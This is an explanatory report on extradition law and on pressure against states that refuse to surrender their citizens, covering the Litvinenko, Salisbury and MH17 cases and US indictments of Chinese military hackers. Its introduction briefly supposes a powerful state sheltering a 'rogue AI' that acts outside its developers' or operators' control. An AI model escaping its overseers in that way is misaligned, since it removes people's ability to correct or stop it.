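# Powerful states that refuse to extradite indicted suspects, and what pressure on them achieves

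## How extradition works and when a state may refuse

Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment. The requesting state seeks the person, and the host state is where the person is located. Most cases are routine police work, but not those in which the host is Russia or China and the suspect is one of its citizens, charged abroad with murder, espionage or extortion and perhaps working for the host government at the time of the alleged crime. Both countries' laws forbid extraditing their citizens, so other governments publish charges, impose sanctions, wait for suspects to travel abroad, or bargain. The record of these measures is also relevant to a hypothetical case in which a powerful state shelters a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers or any lawful operator.

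### From charge to surrender

States do not extradite people who are merely under investigation, according to *The Consular Role in International Extradition*, a U.S. State Department handbook for embassy staff. An American prosecutor therefore needs a formal accusation and an arrest warrant before requesting extradition. The prosecutor then goes to a specialist office in Washington, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Extradition And Related Matters* forbids prosecutors from independently asking foreign colleagues for an arrest.

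That office helps build the file, which contains a sworn statement of the facts, the text of the relevant laws, the charge, the warrant, and evidence that a crime took place and that the person sought is the right one. Translation alone can take three weeks. State Department lawyers check the file again, and the embassy delivers it to the host country's foreign ministry with a diplomatic note.

If the suspect might flee in the meantime, the requesting state can ask for a provisional arrest, in which the host's police detain the suspect before the extradition papers arrive. Under the Council of Europe's *European Convention on Extradition* (1957), a treaty that many European states share, the host may release the suspect if the papers have not arrived after 18 days, and may not hold the suspect provisionally for more than 40. The National People's Congress' *Extradition Law of the People's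 Republic of China* (2000) allows 30 days, with a possible 15 more. An Interpol Red Notice, an alert sent to police forces in many countries, is enough for an arrest in some places, but not in the United States.

Next a court in the host state reviews the request. This is not a trial, and the judge does not decide guilt. An American judge who hears a foreign request asks

- whether a treaty is in force,
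- whether the person in the dock is the person named in the request,
- whether the treaty covers the offence,
- whether there is probable cause to believe the person committed it,
- and whether the treaty contains a ground that requires refusal.

Most treaties also require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries, usually one that carries at least a year in prison. When the United States requests extradition, its prosecutor cannot appear before the foreign court and must make the whole case in writing. Appeals are common and can take a long time.

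A court ruling in favour of extradition does not guarantee surrender. In the United States, the judge only certifies that the person may be extradited, and the Secretary of State or a delegate makes the final decision and signs the surrender warrant. China also requires approval from both the courts and the government. A Higher People's Court rules on the request, and the Supreme People's Court reviews that ruling. The courts can block extradition, but if they approve it, the State Council, China's cabinet, can still refuse.

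Finally, the host state hands the person to escort officers from the requesting state. Under the rule of specialty, the requesting state may then try the person only for the offences for which the host granted extradition, with some exceptions.

Once the diplomatic note arrives, the host state's officials, judges and ministers make every important decision under their own law. The requesting state can supply more documents and wait. This works well between governments that trust each other and expect to need the same favour, but it gives the requesting state very little leverage over a government that would rather keep the suspect.

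### When there is no treaty

The Congressional Research Service's *Extradition To and From the United States* (2010) calls extradition to or from the United States "a creature of treaty". American law allows it without a treaty only in narrow circumstances, mainly for foreigners who have committed violent crimes against Americans abroad. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, but it has none with Russia, and none with China, as The Straits Times' *China's top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* notes. ProPublica's *Operation Fox Hunt*, an investigation of China's pursuit of fugitives overseas, attributes the lack of a treaty with China partly to well-documented problems in the Chinese justice system.

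Without a treaty, the host state has no general duty to surrender anyone, though it may choose to. Some states extradite as a courtesy, and most of those want a promise that the other side would do the same. China's law requires such a promise from any country that has no treaty with it. The United States would struggle to give one, since its own statute would stop it from keeping the promise in most cases. The U.S. State Department explains that, in practice, the United States also does not extradite to a country solely on the basis of a multilateral convention against a particular crime.

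A government can bypass extradition by deporting a foreign suspect under its immigration law to a country where police are waiting, with much the same result. American immigration officers returned a drug suspect to China this way in April 2026, according to *Chinese drug fugitive repatriated from U.S.* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Deportation works only if the suspect is a foreigner in the host state, so Russia could not use it to hand over a Russian. The U.S. Department of Justice recommends it only for fugitives who are neither nationals nor lawful residents of the country where they are hiding.

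A treaty would not guarantee extradition either. The Council of Europe's convention bars extradition for political and military offences, for offences too old to prosecute, and for acts on which the host's courts have already passed final judgment. A host may also refuse if the suspect could face the death penalty and the requesting state does not give sufficient assurance against it. China's law adds the risk of torture as a ground for refusal, and prohibits any extradition that would impair the country's "sovereignty, security or public interests". A lawyer could probably argue that almost any espionage case falls under that last clause.

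### The nationality exception

For Russian and Chinese citizens, though, the lawyer has a simpler argument, the nationality exception. This is a rule of law or treaty that lets a state refuse to extradite its own citizens, and it comes in stronger and weaker forms.

Article 6 of the 1957 convention gives each state "the right to refuse extradition of its nationals", but a government may still surrender a citizen if it wishes. China's law is stricter. It separates the grounds on which China may reject a request from those on which it must, and Article 8 makes Chinese nationality a mandatory ground. Russia's rule is in its constitution. Under Article 61, as quoted in Hansard (1995), the record of the British parliament, a Russian citizen "cannot be…extradited to another state".

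That quotation comes from a written question in the House of Lords, in which Lord Kennet asked whether the British government had noticed the new Russian article. Baroness Chalker replied that it was "not an unusual position to take", since many of Britain's partners in the European Union had similar provisions in their constitutions. Twelve years later Britain and Russia were quarrelling over the same article, but she was right that the exception is an ordinary part of European law. Invoking it does not in itself show that a state is flouting the law. The reasoning is understandable, since a government owes its citizens protection and may distrust foreign courts, and in many such countries the domestic courts can try a citizen for a crime committed abroad.

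The United States opposes the exception for nationals. Some of its older treaties include this exception, but the government no longer negotiates new treaties with countries that will not commit to extraditing their nationals.

Russia's bar on extraditing its own citizens may be less firm in practice than in the text of Article 61. In 2007 Svetlana Gannushkina, who chaired the Russian human-rights group Civic Assistance, told RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that Russia had already extradited its own citizens several times. She said it had often revoked their citizenship afterwards or questioned whether they ever had it. Her first example was Murad Garabaev, a dual citizen whom Russia sent to Turkmenistan in 2002 and who came back after the European Court of Human Rights became involved. Gannushkina was an advocate, and her cases concern people wanted by friendly Central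 Asian governments. Still, if she is right, Russian officials follow Article 61 most strictly when they don't want to surrender the person anyway.

Article 8's ban on surrendering Chinese citizens did not apply in a 2026 case because the fugitive was a US national, according to Global Times' *China repatriates US fugitive suspected of committing serious violent crimes to US*. Chinese police handed him to American officers at Shanghai Pudong airport on 23 July, as Xinhua's *China repatriates U.S. fugitive wanted for serious violent crimes* (2026) reports. The U.S. Marshals Service's *'15 Most Wanted' Fugitive Hiers Back in U.S. to Face Justice* identifies him as Dan Hiers Jr., a former police officer from South Carolina. Police there allege that he shot his sleeping wife in 2005, and he also faces a charge of sexual misconduct with a minor.

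CBS News' *Ex-South Carolina police officer wanted for wife's murder extradited from China* (2026) called this an extradition, but the U.S. Marshals called it a "coordinated removal" and the Chinese government called it a repatriation. Their wording suggests that China used some route other than its extradition law, though neither government has described the proceedings.

The handover was also slow. *Former Charleston Cop's 21-Year Flight From Justice Ends* (Wood, 2026) says that a woman in China reportedly recognised Hiers in September 2018, and that local media reported at the time that he was in Chinese custody. Nearly eight more years passed before he was handed over, and the Marshals have not explained the delay. Three days before the handover, the United States had returned to China a suspect in a kidnapping and murder in the Philippines, according to Xinhua's *Key suspect in overseas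 kidnapping, murder of Chinese national repatriated from U.S.* (2026). The day after the handover, the director of the FBI met China's minister of public security in Beijing. Chinese officials credited an understanding between the two presidents. This does not prove that Hiers was part of a trade, but it suggests that the state of relations mattered at least as much as the merits of the request. And this was an easy case, because China had no visible reason to protect him.

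### The extradite-or-prosecute rule

The usual answer to the nationality exception is the extradite-or-prosecute rule, under which a state that will not surrender a suspect should try the suspect itself. Several conventions on particular crimes contain this rule, including the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking, and Article 6 of the Council of Europe's convention contains a weaker form of it. Under Article 6, a state that refuses to extradite a citizen must, if the requesting state asks, submit the case to its own authorities "in order that proceedings may be taken if they are considered appropriate". The requesting state sends its evidence, and the refusing state reports the result.

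The host state must submit the case to its prosecutors, but it does not have to hold a trial, because the prosecutors may review the file and decide that proceedings are not appropriate. This may be good enough when the suspect is a private individual, but when the suspect is an officer of the host's own intelligence service, the requesting state must send its evidence to the government it is accusing.

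A domestic trial can also rule out extradition permanently, because under the convention a final judgment in the host state bars extradition for the same offence. Even a decision to drop the case permits refusal. A lenient or staged trial would therefore protect the suspect better than no trial. The U.S. Department of Justice also objects that asking a country to prosecute its own citizen may undercut American efforts to make that country abandon the nationality exception.

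### Other forms of pressure, and how to judge them

When an extradition request fails or would be pointless, governments can use other measures, such as publishing an indictment or imposing targeted sanctions. An indictment is a formal criminal charge, which in the United States a grand jury can issue without the accused being present. It is normally a step towards a trial, but prosecutors can also publish one when they have little hope of an arrest. Targeted sanctions freeze the assets of named people or organisations, restrict their travel, or prohibit others from doing business with them. A government can impose sanctions without the host state's cooperation, but they only affect targets that have money, travel plans or business partners within that government's reach.

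Compellence is the use of threats to make a state do something, such as hand over a suspect. It succeeds only if the host state visibly gives way. Deterrence is the use of threats to stop a state from acting, for instance from ordering the next hack or killing. A deterred host does nothing and can claim it never intended to act, which saves it embarrassment but makes deterrence hard to verify. The same sanction can be aimed at both goals and achieve only one.

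So it matters what counts as success. The cases in the following sections produced results of very different kinds, and it helps to rank them by how much they demand of the host:

1. Surrender: the host hands the suspect over.
2. Trial in the host state: the host's courts try the suspect in earnest.
3. A change in the host's conduct: the government stops, or at least reduces, the activity behind the charges.
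4. Confinement: the suspect stays free but cannot safely leave the host's territory.
5. Disruption: the suspect loses money, equipment, partners or anonymity, and the work suffers.
6. A public record: the requesting state sets out its evidence for other governments, victims and historians.

The bottom three require no cooperation from the host state. A prosecutor can create a public record in an afternoon by unsealing an indictment, so the record is not evidence of whether pressure influenced anyone. A change in conduct would matter a great deal, but outsiders can rarely observe it directly, and a lull in hacking may have causes unrelated to the sanctions that came before it.

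Surrender is the strictest test of whether pressure on the host state has worked, because the result is hard to dispute. The host must visibly act against its own preference, in a way it cannot easily reverse. If the suspect worked for the state, surrender also gives a foreign court a witness to the state's operations. An arrest in a third country may bring the suspect before the same court, but the requesting state has then bypassed the host rather than changed its behavior. Surrender is not always the most important result, however. A hospital that fears ransomware would probably prefer that the attacks stop, even if nobody stands trial.

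## The Litvinenko case: request, refusal and Britain's response

Russia cited Article 61 in 2007 when it refused Britain's request to extradite Andrei Lugovoi for the murder of Alexander Litvinenko. Litvinenko had been an officer in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In 1998 he publicly alleged that the service had given him unlawful orders, including one to look into assassinating the businessman Boris Berezovsky. He left Russia in 2000 and received asylum in Britain, where he investigated links between Russian intelligence and organised crime. He became a British citizen on 13 October 2006, according to *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in a case brought by his widow.

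### The killing and the charge

Three days after the citizenship ceremony, Litvinenko met Lugovoi and another Russian, Dmitry Kovtun, in a London boardroom. Lugovoi was a former KGB officer who owned a security company and sometimes worked with Litvinenko. Litvinenko vomited that evening and blamed food poisoning. On 1 November he met the two men again, in a hotel bar, and drank green tea from a pot that was already on the table. He died on 23 November, a few hours after tests confirmed that his body contained polonium-210, a rare radioactive isotope.

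The police examined more than sixty sites for traces of polonium. They found contamination in the two men's hotel rooms, on aircraft seats, at a football stadium and inside the spout of the teapot. They never tested one of the aircraft, which was due in London the day after Britain warned Russia about possible contamination but did not arrive.

On 22 May 2007 the Crown Prosecution Service, which decides on charges in England independently of ministers, concluded that it had enough evidence to charge Lugovoi with murder. It concluded the same about Kovtun in 2011. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, told Parliament that Russia received the request for Lugovoi's extradition on 28 May 2007 and refused it in a letter of 6 July (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 2007). The European Court dates the request to 22 May and the refusal to 5 July, when Russian prosecutors announced it.

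International Law Reporter's legal blog post *The Lugovoi Extradition Request* (2007) described the refusal as predictable and lawful. The European Convention on Extradition had been in force between the two countries since March 2000, but neither had extradited anyone to the other. Britain had made only one earlier request, while Russia had made at least seventeen, all unsuccessful, including one for Berezovsky.

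The post suggests that Britain may have asked anyway in order to take every available legal step, to satisfy opinion at home, or to have an answer ready the next time Russia complained about Berezovsky. An update to the post adds a likelier reason, which is that a refusal gave Britain grounds to act against Moscow over the killing itself. In July 2007 Miliband declined to say whether Russian agencies had played a part, and kept to the charge against Lugovoi. But in 2016 the home secretary, Theresa May, told Parliament that successive governments had considered the murder a state-sponsored act and that this had informed their approach (Hansard, 2016). Ministers in 2007 were not ready to accuse Russia of murder in public, but they could object to Russia's written refusal.

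### Russia's offer of a trial at home

Russian prosecutors said they would consider trying Lugovoi themselves if Britain asked and sent sufficient evidence (RFE/RL, *Russia Refuses To Extradite Litvinenko Suspect*, 2007). Britain turned down this option, which was the convention's weak version of the extradite-or-prosecute rule.

The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had already argued in May that the trial should take place where the evidence was, according to JURIST's *UK renews call for extradition of Litvinenko poisoning death suspect* (2007). The director of public prosecutions, Sir Ken Macdonald, said in July that the trial belonged in London because the victim was British and the crime had taken place there. Downing Street added that it could not be confident a Russian trial would meet acceptable standards, according to *Govt condemns Russia's refusal to cooperate*, a British news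 report. Miliband also said that the British government could be taken to court at home for accepting the offer, because the UN and the EU had both reported that Russia applied its law selectively.

Years later, the government told the European Court that officials had also feared a sham trial that would shift the blame for the murder and let Lugovoi plead double jeopardy if police arrested him outside Russia.

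Britain stopped sending evidence after the refusal, which was sensible but gave Russia a complaint that was partly true. Later in July a Russian prosecutor, Zvyagintsev, said Russia had not received a single official document on the cause of Litvinenko's death, RFE/RL reported. Miliband had told Parliament that Russia already had enough material to see that there was a case to answer, and that it had not asked for more in its refusal letter. The European Court did not rule on Britain's cooperation because nobody had brought a complaint against Britain, but it observed that Russian investigators had cleared both men before they made the disputed requests.

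Some members of Parliament looked for a compromise. When the opposition's William Hague raised the idea of a trial in a third country, Miliband answered that Article 61 would block surrender to any foreign state. A former foreign secretary then proposed that a British court sit in Russia and apply British law. His model was the Lockerbie trial, in which Scottish judges tried two Libyans in the Netherlands for bombing an airliner. This would have avoided Article 61, because Lugovoi would have stayed in Russia. Miliband called the idea ingenious but said it was not open to Britain, since any trial in Russia might face the same legal challenge. That is a weak objection to a trial with British judges. The larger obstacle was that Russia would have had to allow a foreign court on its territory, and it had given no sign that it would.

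### Could Russia have surrendered him?

Britain's ambassador in Moscow, Sir Anthony Brenton, said that the Russian constitution was "capable of interpretation" in some circumstances. He cited Article 34, which prohibits economic activity aimed at monopolisation, as an example, according to a press report reposted by the blog news4daily (2007). JURIST's *Putin rebukes UK ambassador on Russia constitution remarks* took him to mean that Russia routinely ignored parts of its constitution and could therefore extradite Lugovoi. That may have been true of Russian practice, but a government's breaches of some rules are a poor legal argument for breaking another. Vladimir Putin called the suggestion an insult to the Russian people and the British demand "a clear remnant of colonial thinking".

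A more serious argument relies on Article 15(4) of the constitution, under which a treaty's rules apply where they differ from Russian law. The human-rights advocate Svetlana Gannushkina argued to RFE/RL that this obliged Russia to extradite Lugovoi. Daniel Tarschys, a former secretary-general of the Council of Europe, also argued against the refusal in a letter to the Financial Times, reproduced in *Russia Can Legally Extradite Lugovoi* (Amsterdam, 2007). He wrote that a later article of the constitution allows extradition on the basis of a federal law or treaty, and that the declarations Russia attached when it ratified the convention did not justify the refusal.

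Both arguments fail. The convention lets a state refuse to extradite its nationals, so even if it overrides Russian law, it does not require Russia to extradite its own. *The Lugovoy Extradition Case* (2008), an article in a British law journal, records that Russia also attached a declaration repeating the ban in Article 61, so Tarschys was wrong about the declarations. The later article he mentioned appears to be Article 63, which covers extradition in general and is most naturally read as applying to everyone whom Article 61 does not protect. Article 15(4) does not clearly place treaties above the constitution, since Article 15(1) gives the constitution supreme force.

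Russia had surrendered its own citizens before, but those cases were an awkward precedent for Britain to cite. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over one of them, the Garabaev case, on 7 June 2007, ten days after the date Miliband gave for Britain's request.

The remaining option was to change the constitution. Miliband told Parliament that he wanted Russia's help in overcoming the obstacle, not a legal argument about what the Russian text meant. He noted that Germany and other countries had amended their constitutions to allow for the European arrest warrant, a fast-track surrender procedure within the EU. But Article 61 is in the Russian constitution's chapter on rights, which Article 135 bars parliament from amending. To change it, Russia would have had to convene a special assembly and adopt a new constitution. Putin could probably have arranged that, but it was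 a great deal to ask for one murder trial.

Russia was within its rights to refuse extradition, though the Foreign Office still said in 2016 that it did not accept that extradition was impossible. Russia's position was much weaker on its other duty, to investigate its citizen properly if it kept him, and the European Court eventually ruled against it on this point.

### The measures of July 2007

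Miliband announced Britain's response on 16 July. He gave it three aims: to advance the judicial process, to bring home to Russia the consequences of not cooperating, and to emphasise Britain's commitment to the safety of its citizens and visitors. The measures were

- the expulsion of four diplomats from the Russian embassy, whom observers took to be intelligence officers,
- a review of cooperation with Russia, beginning with the suspension of talks on easier visas and tighter visa practice for Russian officials,
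- a warning that Lugovoi could face extradition to Britain if he travelled abroad,
- and talks with EU partners about taking the case into account in their own dealings with Russia.

Britain also suspended official contact with the FSB, which it believed had been involved in the murder.

Russia expelled four British diplomats in return. Its deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, announced a halt to cooperation with Britain on counter-terrorism, according to DW's *Frosty Ties* (2007). He accused Britain of punishing Russia for observing its own constitution. He said Britain had refused to extradite 21 people to Russia, and that if Russia had responded to those refusals as Britain had, it would have expelled more than 80 British diplomats. Miliband rejected the comparison. He said people in Britain could resist extradition under European human-rights law, and that they succeeded because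 of concerns about conditions in Russia. This was a good legal answer, but it was unlikely to persuade the Russian government, because Britain had given asylum to Berezovsky.

Britain received less European support than it had hoped. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, backed the expulsions and hoped good cooperation would resume quickly. The French foreign ministry called on Russia to respond constructively to the British request, while Luxembourg's foreign minister publicly asked whether quiet diplomacy could have settled the matter.

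Neither side wanted to disturb trade. Brenton told reporters that he expected economic ties to keep growing, and Grushko said Russia would take business interests into account when choosing its reply. British firms had invested nearly €4 billion in Russian energy the year before. Less than two weeks after Miliband's statement, Britain's energy minister made a scheduled visit to Russia. Even the visa measures had little immediate effect, at least according to the Russian foreign ministry, which said on 25 July that neither country's visa regulations had changed.

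Britain's response therefore did Russia little harm. Russia lost four embassy posts, its officials waited longer for visas, and the two countries' security services, which already distrusted each other, broke off contact. Britain exempted trade, the part of the relationship that Russia valued most. Yet it wanted Russia to set aside a constitutional right and hand over a former KGB officer who, if the suspicions about the FSB were correct, could tell a London court who had sent him and where the polonium had come from. No government would have agreed to that under such light pressure.

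Several members of Parliament noticed the mismatch. Andrew Mackinlay doubted that the response would be effective and predicted that Britain would eventually let the diplomats' posts fill up again "by creep". Another member asked Miliband whether he believed anything in his statement would cause Russia to amend its constitution and extradite the suspect. Miliband replied that the statement would help advance his three aims, which did not explicitly include the suspect's surrender, and he did not claim that surrender would follow.

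The threat of arrest abroad was the only measure aimed at Lugovoi himself. International Law Reporter said he could travel safely only to countries with no extradition relations with Britain. Interfax's *Litvinenko case still hampers cooperation between Russian, British special services* reported that in September 2008, more than a year after the request, Brenton said on Russian radio that he still saw no progress, though he thought some might be possible in two or three years.

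### A seat in the Duma

On 15 September 2007 Vladimir Zhirinovsky, leader of the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party of Russia, gave Lugovoi second place on the party's list for the Duma, the lower house of parliament. Lugovoi had no political experience and had not been involved in the party before. He won a seat on 2 December, which gave him parliamentary immunity, and was re-elected in 2011 and 2016.

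Article 61 already prevented Lugovoi's extradition, so immunity mattered only for the trial at home that Russia had offered instead. Russia's lawyers later told the European Court that his election had given him immunity from prosecution. The court did not accept this excuse, because the Duma can lift a member's immunity and did so eight times between 2010 and 2019, in cases ranging from fraud to violence against a police officer. It found no sign that anyone had explored lifting Lugovoi's. He had also lived in Russia without immunity for the first year after the murder.

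In 2015, while a British judge was hearing evidence that Andrei Lugovoi had murdered Litvinenko, Putin gave Lugovoi a state honour. By January 2016 Lugovoi was second in command of the Duma's security committee, according to Andy Burnham, then Labour's shadow home secretary.

### The public inquiry

An English criminal court would not ordinarily try a man who had never appeared before it, so Britain looked for another way to establish what had happened. In November 2006 a coroner had opened an inquest, a public investigation into the cause of a death, but he adjourned it for nearly five years in case prosecutors obtained a trial. By 2011 he saw no realistic prospect of one. Sir Robert Owen, a High Court judge, then took over the inquest, but he could not consider the British government's secret material on the Russian state's possible role, because the law did not allow an inquest to hear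 evidence in private.

Owen asked for a public inquiry, which could hold closed sessions. The home secretary, Theresa May, refused, partly for diplomatic reasons. Litvinenko's widow, Marina, challenged the refusal in court and won. May announced the inquiry on 22 July 2014, five days after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. By then, relations with Russia had deteriorated so far that Britain had much less to protect.

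The inquiry heard 62 witnesses over 34 days of open hearings and also held closed sessions. Russia's Investigative Committee, which had joined the inquest, did not apply to take part. Kovtun offered to testify by video link, then withdrew shortly before he was due to appear. Russia also refused to let the inquiry use the records of Lugovoi's and Kovtun's interviews in Moscow. Britain had obtained them for a criminal investigation, and under British law it needed Russia's consent to use them for anything else. Owen drew no adverse conclusion from any of these absences.

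In his inquiry report of January 2016, Sir Robert Owen said he was sure, to the standard of a criminal court, that Lugovoi and Kovtun had put polonium in the teapot intending to kill, that they had made an earlier attempt on 16 October, and that they were acting for somebody else. He found a "strong probability" that the FSB had directed Lugovoi, and concluded that Putin and Nikolai Patrushev, who headed the FSB at the time, had probably approved the operation. The inquiry had no power to decide criminal or civil liability.

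The British government had few further penalties to impose. May announced that the Treasury would freeze the two men's assets, though neither was known to have substantial assets in Britain. She told Parliament that Interpol notices and European arrest warrants were already in place, and asked prosecutors to consider whether they could do more. When Burnham suggested a law like America's Magnitsky Act, which lets a government sanction foreigners over human-rights abuses, May replied that entry bans made little sense because Britain wanted both men to come and face trial.

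Burnham thought the response far too weak and said it could "send a dangerous signal to Russia". He asked about expelling every FSB officer in Britain, imposing sanctions on people whom Marina Litvinenko accused of helping the killers, and reconsidering the 2018 World Cup in Russia. May answered that Britain would engage with Russia "guardedly", because it still needed to deal with Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, over Syria and other matters.

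### *Carter v. Russia*

Marina Litvinenko applied to the European Court of Human Rights in May 2007 under the name Carter, which the family took in Britain. More than fourteen years later, on 21 September 2021, the court held by six votes to one that Russia was responsible for the killing and for failing to investigate it.

The judges first decided that they could use Owen's report. Russia called the inquiry one-sided, but the court found that Owen had been independent and thorough, and that Russia had chosen not to take part. It also noted that the police investigation pointed to the same two men.

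The court then considered jurisdiction. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty from the extradition convention, a state has obligations only to people within its jurisdiction, and Litvinenko was in London. The court reasoned that a state can also exercise jurisdiction through agents who have physical power over someone abroad, and that two men who knowingly put a lethal poison in Litvinenko's drink had that kind of power over his life. The convention therefore applied if they were acting for Russia.

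Owen had found it only probable that Lugovoi and Kovtun were acting for the Russian state. The court held that the rarity of the poison, the absence of any personal motive and the failure of every rival theory established a strong initial case that they were. It then shifted the burden of proof to Russia. The killers might have belonged to a rogue operation that the state had not authorised, but only Russia had the information to show this. Because Russia had used its constitution to keep the suspects beyond any other country's reach, the court expected it to carry out a meticulous investigation. Russia had not done so, and it would not give the court the investigation file. The judges therefore inferred that Lugovoi and Kovtun had acted as Russian agents.

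Britain had failed to overcome Article 61 in 2007, but the court held the refusal to extradite against Russia. It ruled that a state that keeps exclusive control of a suspect must investigate him, and that judges may draw conclusions if it does not. The court did not object to the nationality exception itself.

Dmitry Dedov, the Russian judge, dissented. He argued that Russia could not investigate properly while Britain held back the physical evidence, that nobody had matched the polonium to a Russian source, and that both men had left state service in the 1990s. He also suggested that third parties, possibly British intelligence, had followed the two men around London planting contamination, which is far-fetched. His objection about proof was stronger. The court treated as established what Owen had found only probable, and it could do so only by counting Russia's silence as evidence. But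 Dedov accepted that Russia had been silent, and the court was unanimous in finding that Russia had wrongly withheld material.

The court ordered Russia to pay Marina Litvinenko €100,000 in damages and €22,500 in costs. Six months later the Council of Europe expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, which left little prospect of enforcing the judgment. Kovtun died in Moscow in June 2022, reportedly of Covid-19, without ever standing trial.

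### Salisbury and flight MH17

Britain handled its next major case differently. In March 2018 attackers used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer living in Salisbury, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later came into contact with the poison and died. When British prosecutors charged two Russians that September, they obtained European arrest warrants but announced that they would not ask Russia to hand the men over, because it had made clear in earlier cases that its constitution did not permit extradition.

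This saved time and denied Russia another chance to present a refusal as loyalty to its constitution. Britain gave up little, because ministers had accused the Russian state directly within days of the attack and no longer needed a refusal as grounds for action.

The Netherlands went further than Britain could with an inquiry, by convicting suspects in their absence (in absentia) over the downing of flight MH17, which killed all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. In November 2022 a court in The Hague found two Russians and a Ukrainian guilty of murder and sentenced them to life imprisonment. It acquitted a fourth man, the only one who had sent lawyers to defend him. Russia has also used trials in absentia, and convicted Litvinenko in one in 2002.

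A trial in absentia produces a verdict and a sentence, which neither Owen nor the European Court could impose on an individual. The acquittal also suggests that the Dutch judges did not simply endorse the prosecution's case. However, a court hears less from the defence when the accused stay away, and a convicted person caught later may be entitled to a new trial. The Dutch convictions did no more than the British inquiry to bring suspects into custody, and all three convicted men remained out of Dutch prison.

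### Would a harsher response have worked?

Critics argue that Britain's mild policy after 2006 invited the attack in Salisbury. They have a good deal of evidence that Britain wanted to move on from the murder. The government's 2010 defence review listed Russia among the countries with which it hoped to build closer security ties. In 2011 David Cameron, then prime minister, said that Britain's position on the murder had not changed but that he still wanted a better relationship with Russia. Between 2008 and early 2015 Britain issued 706 investor visas to wealthy Russians. A Treasury minister described the 2016 asset freeze as a deterrent, and the Treasury renewed it on 22 January 2018, less than six weeks before the Skripals were poisoned.

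Sceptics argue that nothing Britain could realistically have done would have made Russia surrender Lugovoi, and on this point they are almost certainly right. If Owen's findings are correct, a trial in London could have implicated Russia's president, and no number of expulsions or frozen accounts would have outweighed that risk. Russia likewise did not hand over the Salisbury suspects after Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats in 2018 and its allies expelled more than a hundred others.

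But the critics are mainly talking about deterrence, and the failure to obtain Lugovoi does not refute them. A government deciding whether to order a second killing in Britain would have seen that the first had brought it few consequences. Sanctions on senior officials and their money in 2007 might have changed that government's decision, even if they left Lugovoi safe in the Duma, but nobody can show that they would have. The large expulsions of 2018 did not obviously stop such killings either. In August 2019 a gunman in Berlin murdered Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a case that Marina Litvinenko's lawyers cited to the European Court as part of the same Russian pattern. Still, because Britain tied its response so closely to an extradition request that it expected to fail, it spent years seeking Lugovoi and put much less effort into deterring another murder.

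## US indictments of Chinese military and intelligence hackers

When the United States began charging Chinese state hackers in 2014, it had no more hope of extraditing them than Britain had of extraditing Lugovoi. Prosecutors published the charges anyway and have done so many times since. Most of the accused have stayed in China. The main evidence that the charges influenced the Chinese government is a promise President Xi Jinping made in September 2015, but experts disagree about what led to it and how far China kept it.

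### What an indictment does without an arrest

Criminal charges for hacking can take years to prepare, while a government can accuse another at a press conference. But charges have advantages, which Maurer and Hinck (2019) describe in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* Charges name individuals, while most public accusations name a country or an agency. Prosecutors must also persuade a grand jury or a judge that there is probable cause, and they often publish much of their evidence. Intelligence assessments, by contrast, may depend on secret sources that outsiders cannot check.

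The law professor Chimène Keitner writes in *Attribution by Indictment* that Justice Department rules require prosecutors to believe they could probably win a conviction with admissible evidence. Intelligence agencies may say how confident they are in their findings, but prosecutors state the accusations in an indictment without qualification.

This makes the accusation more credible, though not as credible as a conviction. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side, and no defence lawyer challenges the evidence while the accused stay in China. Prosecutors might not want a trial anyway. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, thought it would be "hugely difficult" to prove the first set of charges in court without revealing a lot about how the United States spies on the Chinese government (*Why Did DOJ Indict the Chinese Military Officers?*, 2014).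 He also expected a dispute over whether foreign officers are immune from prosecution, though he thought the officers would probably lose it.

Charges have practical uses too. They give the FBI grounds for an arrest, so the accused take a risk whenever they visit a country with a US extradition treaty. The Treasury can impose sanctions on the people named, as it did with Iranian and Russian hackers. In 2018 the Commerce Department cut off the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua from American components in the same week that prosecutors charged the company over stolen chip designs. Investigators can also ask a court to let them seize the hackers' servers and web addresses, and officials can release technical details that help other companies check their networks.

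### The charges against Unit 61398

According to Keitner, about two years before the first charges, two senior American officials privately confronted their counterparts in Beijing with proof that the Chinese military was hacking American companies, and Barack Obama raised the matter with Xi. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) filed a 56-page indictment under seal on 1 May and made it public on 19 May. It charged five officers in Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The United States had never before charged people working for a foreign state with this kind of hacking. Prosecutors listed the officers' online aliases, such as UglyGorilla and KandyGoo, and the Justice Department put their photographs on wanted posters.

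The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the press release for the case, describes six victims:

- Westinghouse, which was building four nuclear power plants in China, lost designs for the plants' pipework and executives' emails about its Chinese business partner.
- SolarWorld, a solar manufacturer, lost thousands of files, including its lawyers' advice on a trade case, at about the time the US government found that Chinese rivals were selling below fair value.
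- U.S. Steel received emails carrying malware shortly before a preliminary ruling in a trade case that involved Chinese steelmakers, and a hacker then copied descriptions of its computers.
- Allegheny Technologies, a metals company in a trade dispute with a Chinese state-owned firm, lost the network credentials of almost every employee.
- The United Steelworkers union lost senior staff's emails about its strategy in trade disputes.
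- Alcoa, an aluminium producer, lost thousands of emails and attachments, some of them about a new partnership with a Chinese state-owned company.

Prosecutors also alleged that between 2006 and at least 2009, the unit assigned one of the five officers, Huang Zhenyu, to do programming work for a Chinese state-owned company. They said this work included building a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

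Each officer faced 31 counts, of which 29 concerned hacking and identity theft, one economic espionage and one the theft of trade secrets. Apart from Westinghouse's designs and SolarWorld's production data, most of what the officers allegedly took concerned negotiations and lawsuits rather than technology. This was awkward for the United States, which wanted China to accept that spying for national security is normal but stealing secrets to help companies is not. Goldsmith noted that spying on firms during trade disputes sounded rather like something the United States does itself.

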